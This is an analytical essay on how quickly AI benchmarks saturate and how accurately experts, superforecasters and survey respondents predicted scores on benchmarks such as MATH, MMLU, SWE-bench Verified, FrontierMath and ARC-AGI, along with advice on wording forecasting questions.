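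Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the effect of test size is partly due to the saturation index itself, which is lower for larger tests by definition. If the 43% figure is roughly right, many benchmarks stop separating the leading models within two years.

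Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the standard error of that share would be 25 percentage points, which is too large to rule out considerable protection. Private test sets may also protect against contamination even if they don't delay saturation, because better models can reach the ceiling without having seen the test questions.

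### Which benchmarks get counted

Researchers mostly study benchmarks that became famous. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their benchmarks from AI companies' reports and required each of these to appear in at least five reports. A benchmark that models solved within weeks of release would rarely appear that often, and neither would one that was too obscure or too expensive for companies to use. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, so published results can stop while scores are still rising.

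Relying on famous benchmarks can make hard benchmarks seem to last longer or shorter than they usually do. ARC-AGI-1 is well known partly because it lasted so long, and ARC-AGI-3 partly because it was solved so fast. GPQA, which Epoch AI credited with "remarkable staying power", lasted a little over two years.

Filtering questions against current models can lower a benchmark's first score. Suppose a model can never solve half of 1,000 candidate questions and solves each of the others on half of its attempts. The benchmark's makers run it once and keep the 750 questions it fails, so its first score is zero. On a second run, the same model would solve about 125 of the 750, or 17%. Part of the early rise in scores on a filtered benchmark may therefore happen without any improvement in models, which makes the benchmark's life look shorter.

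Kiela and colleagues proposed filtering continuously. On their Dynabench platform, people write questions that fool the current best model, other people check them, and the next round starts with a stronger model. One of its tasks builds on an earlier data set made this way, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. Models that scored above 90% on two ordinary tests of this skill got no more than 50% in that data set's second and third rounds. The makers of such a benchmark can keep it from saturating by adding rounds. But each round has different questions, so researchers can compare models within a round but can't easily measure progress across rounds.

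## What forecasters expected

In August 2021, the best model scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had released it, paid for forecasts of how quickly scores on MATH and three other benchmarks would rise. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best result on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

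| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (labelling images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing matters little for the longer-range forecast of 52% by June 2025, because Minerva nearly reached that score three years early.

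The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict what the MATH score would be in 2026. Minerva's 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a 25% chance to a higher score in 2026.

When the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, the published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. Minerva used both, and voting alone accounted for about 17 of the 38 points by which it beat the forecast.

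Some forecasters did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%.

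### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

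| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were slow to account for Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Google had just published for Minerva. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt suspects that the experts did better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

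These four misses count less against the participants than four independent misses would, because better language models raised all four results. The participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology.

Across all 38 questions resolved so far, the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which favored both rules. On MATH, predicting no change would have been much worse than anything the superforecasters predicted.

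### One quarter's programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the benchmark came out, *LiveCodeBench Pro* had reported a score of 0% on these problems for the best model without external tools.

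Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous four leaders had solved one each. Its score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on other hard problems.

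The question was about the best score on any quarter's set, which makes a high answer more likely. Suppose ten models each have a 14% chance of solving any given problem, independently. On a set of 15 problems, there is about an 80% chance that at least one model solves four or more (a score of at least 27%). In that case, a forecaster who correctly judged the models' ability and answered 14% would have been too low. The panel probably did underestimate the models, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

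### The survey for 2025

The most accurate set of forecasts came from a survey that the website AI Digest ran between November 2024 and January 2025. Its 421 respondents were not typical, since half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
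|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a system starts with, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is much better than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2021.

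The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the actual result, but few respondents may have had good reasons for predicting it. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two groups at roughly 11% and 51%. The 40% came from pooling them, so a different mix of early and late responses would have given a different number.

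### Forecasts that were too fast

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents predicted about 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held the score down, because earlier estimates put their share at 5% to 10%. OpenAI audited the benchmark the following month and found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of it, so faulty tasks are a better explanation than they seemed at the time, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%.

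Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Epoch AI's review reports that its author had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was a reasonable guess.

Crowd forecasts have also been too high. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%. The June 2023 result was 69.6%, just below the middle half of the predictions. In October 2025, another Metaculus question had a median of 51.9% for the best score on the full Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, with the middle half between 40.1% and 62.5%. The best score the Center for AI Safety had measured by late January 2026 was 38.3%, though a question that allows web search and other tools could resolve higher.

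Bolder predictions also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did.

### Two predictions about ARC-AGI

When ARC Prize published o3-preview's results in December 2024, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computation. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3.0%. His prediction was right, but the tested model was weaker than the one he had in mind and ran on a much smaller budget. The 30% limit was also loose enough to fit almost any poor score. He also expected "a smart human" to score over 95%. ARC Prize's average tester scored 60% to 75%, so this prediction was less accurate if he meant people like the testers.

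In July 2026, Alberto said that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and about three months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A forecast based on those two scores depends on the type of curve used to extend them.

| Way of extending the line | After three more months | After six more months |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points | 15% | 23% |
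| Multiply by the same factor | 141% | meaningless |
| Follow an S-shaped curve | 62% | 97% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness after only two months. The S-shaped curve gave the closest forecast, but this was partly luck because it was based on just two data points. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9%, so by that measure Alberto's prediction came true in September.

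He also argued that reaching 50% would depend more on the software around the model than on a smarter model. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports this, since retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled the model's score on the public games. But Astra passed 50% even with the Standard harness, so a better model was enough.

### Predicting scores from computing power

Researchers have tried to forecast benchmark scores with a formula instead of judgement. They usually plot the scores of existing models against the logarithm of the computation used to train them, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the score for a larger model. If three models score 20%, 40% and 65%, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before, the curve predicts about 83% after another tenfold increase.

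In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of some AI models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard and about 18 for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks tend to cancel out.

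The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto predicted models' results on harder tests from their results on easier ones. They used the published scores of about 100 models from many developers, so they didn't have to train any themselves. They based the predictions on a few underlying abilities, which they estimated from each model's scores. Within each family of models, these abilities rose steadily with training computation.

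Such curves are least reliable near the floor. On a test with four options per question, every weak model scores about 25%, so it is almost impossible to tell from the scores which model is closer to improving. A model that gets nothing right on a mathematics test might be one or five generations away from solving many of the problems. Near the ceiling, most curves level off at 100%, but faulty tasks may make the real maximum much lower.

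New methods cause the largest forecasting errors. Chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, but a curve based on training computation would have predicted no change. Sampling more answers can also raise a score without any more training computation. Ruan and colleagues could estimate how the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grows in stronger models, but only because others had already invented and tested it.

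Cotra based her predictions for 2026 on the recent trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than on training computation. She extended the trend from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. A score of 169 implied about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which she lowered to 80% because progress usually slows near the top. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. This approach includes gains from reasoning models as well as from larger ones, but it depends on new methods continuing to arrive at about the same rate.

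### How to word a question

Many of these forecasts are hard to score because the question left something open.

**Tools and attempts.** Shortly after the June 2023 deadline, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a code tool, nearly 15 points above the official result. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such scores counted. One argued that they shouldn't, because the people who set the human baseline had no calculators. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) rejected o3's announced score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it treated the score as the best of five attempts.

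Whether any system would score 85% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks by the end of 2024, if asked early that December, depended on the budget. The answer was yes at $4,560 per task and no at $26. Cotra suggests allowing about what a person would charge for the same task. She thinks the exact limit seldom matters, because AI usually either fails at any realistic price or succeeds cheaply, though it would have mattered a great deal on ARC-AGI-1.

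OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores of 24.5% and 72.6% come largely from different tests. FrontierMath's 40.7% comes from the original problems, and Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of those in the first three tiers. A forecast of 40% might well have been too low for the corrected set.

The available scores depended partly on which models were tested and whether the results were published. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, because nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. On Cybench, some respondents guessed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous, so they were partly predicting what companies would publish. The starting figure they received was also out of date, since a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1.

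Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) ended with a median forecast of 95.05%, and the result was 94.8%. OpenAI published that result in September 2024, and the question stayed open until the following January, so forecasters could already see the result before the question closed. Judging their foresight would require the median from 2022 or 2023.

A question about ARC-AGI-3 that settles these points might read: "What is the highest score that ARC Prize will publish by 31 December 2026 for a single run on the 55 semi-private games, using the Standard harness, costing at most $30,000, and scored under the April 2026 rule?" Astra's 62.7% would count because that run cost $26,098. None of Astra's runs would count if the limit were $10,000.

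### Accurate scores and useful work

The forecasters who did so well on the 2025 benchmarks underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling a better estimate of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The underestimate is some evidence against the view that benchmarks always run ahead of practical value.

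Revenue is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because customers may pay for tools they are only trying out. RE-Bench seems to be a more direct measure of AI research, and the forecast for it was nearly exact. But its tasks give quick feedback and mostly involve one job at a time, whereas real research projects can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A system that beats the human reference on RE-Bench may still be unable to run such a project.

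People can also agree about future scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected artificial general intelligence around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, thought it was decades away, largely because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to it. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

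Forecasts of practical achievements would be more informative, but they are harder to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party but not write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics journal would publish. After AI proved a series of theorems that summer, she decided that the second prediction had failed, but when she checked for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.
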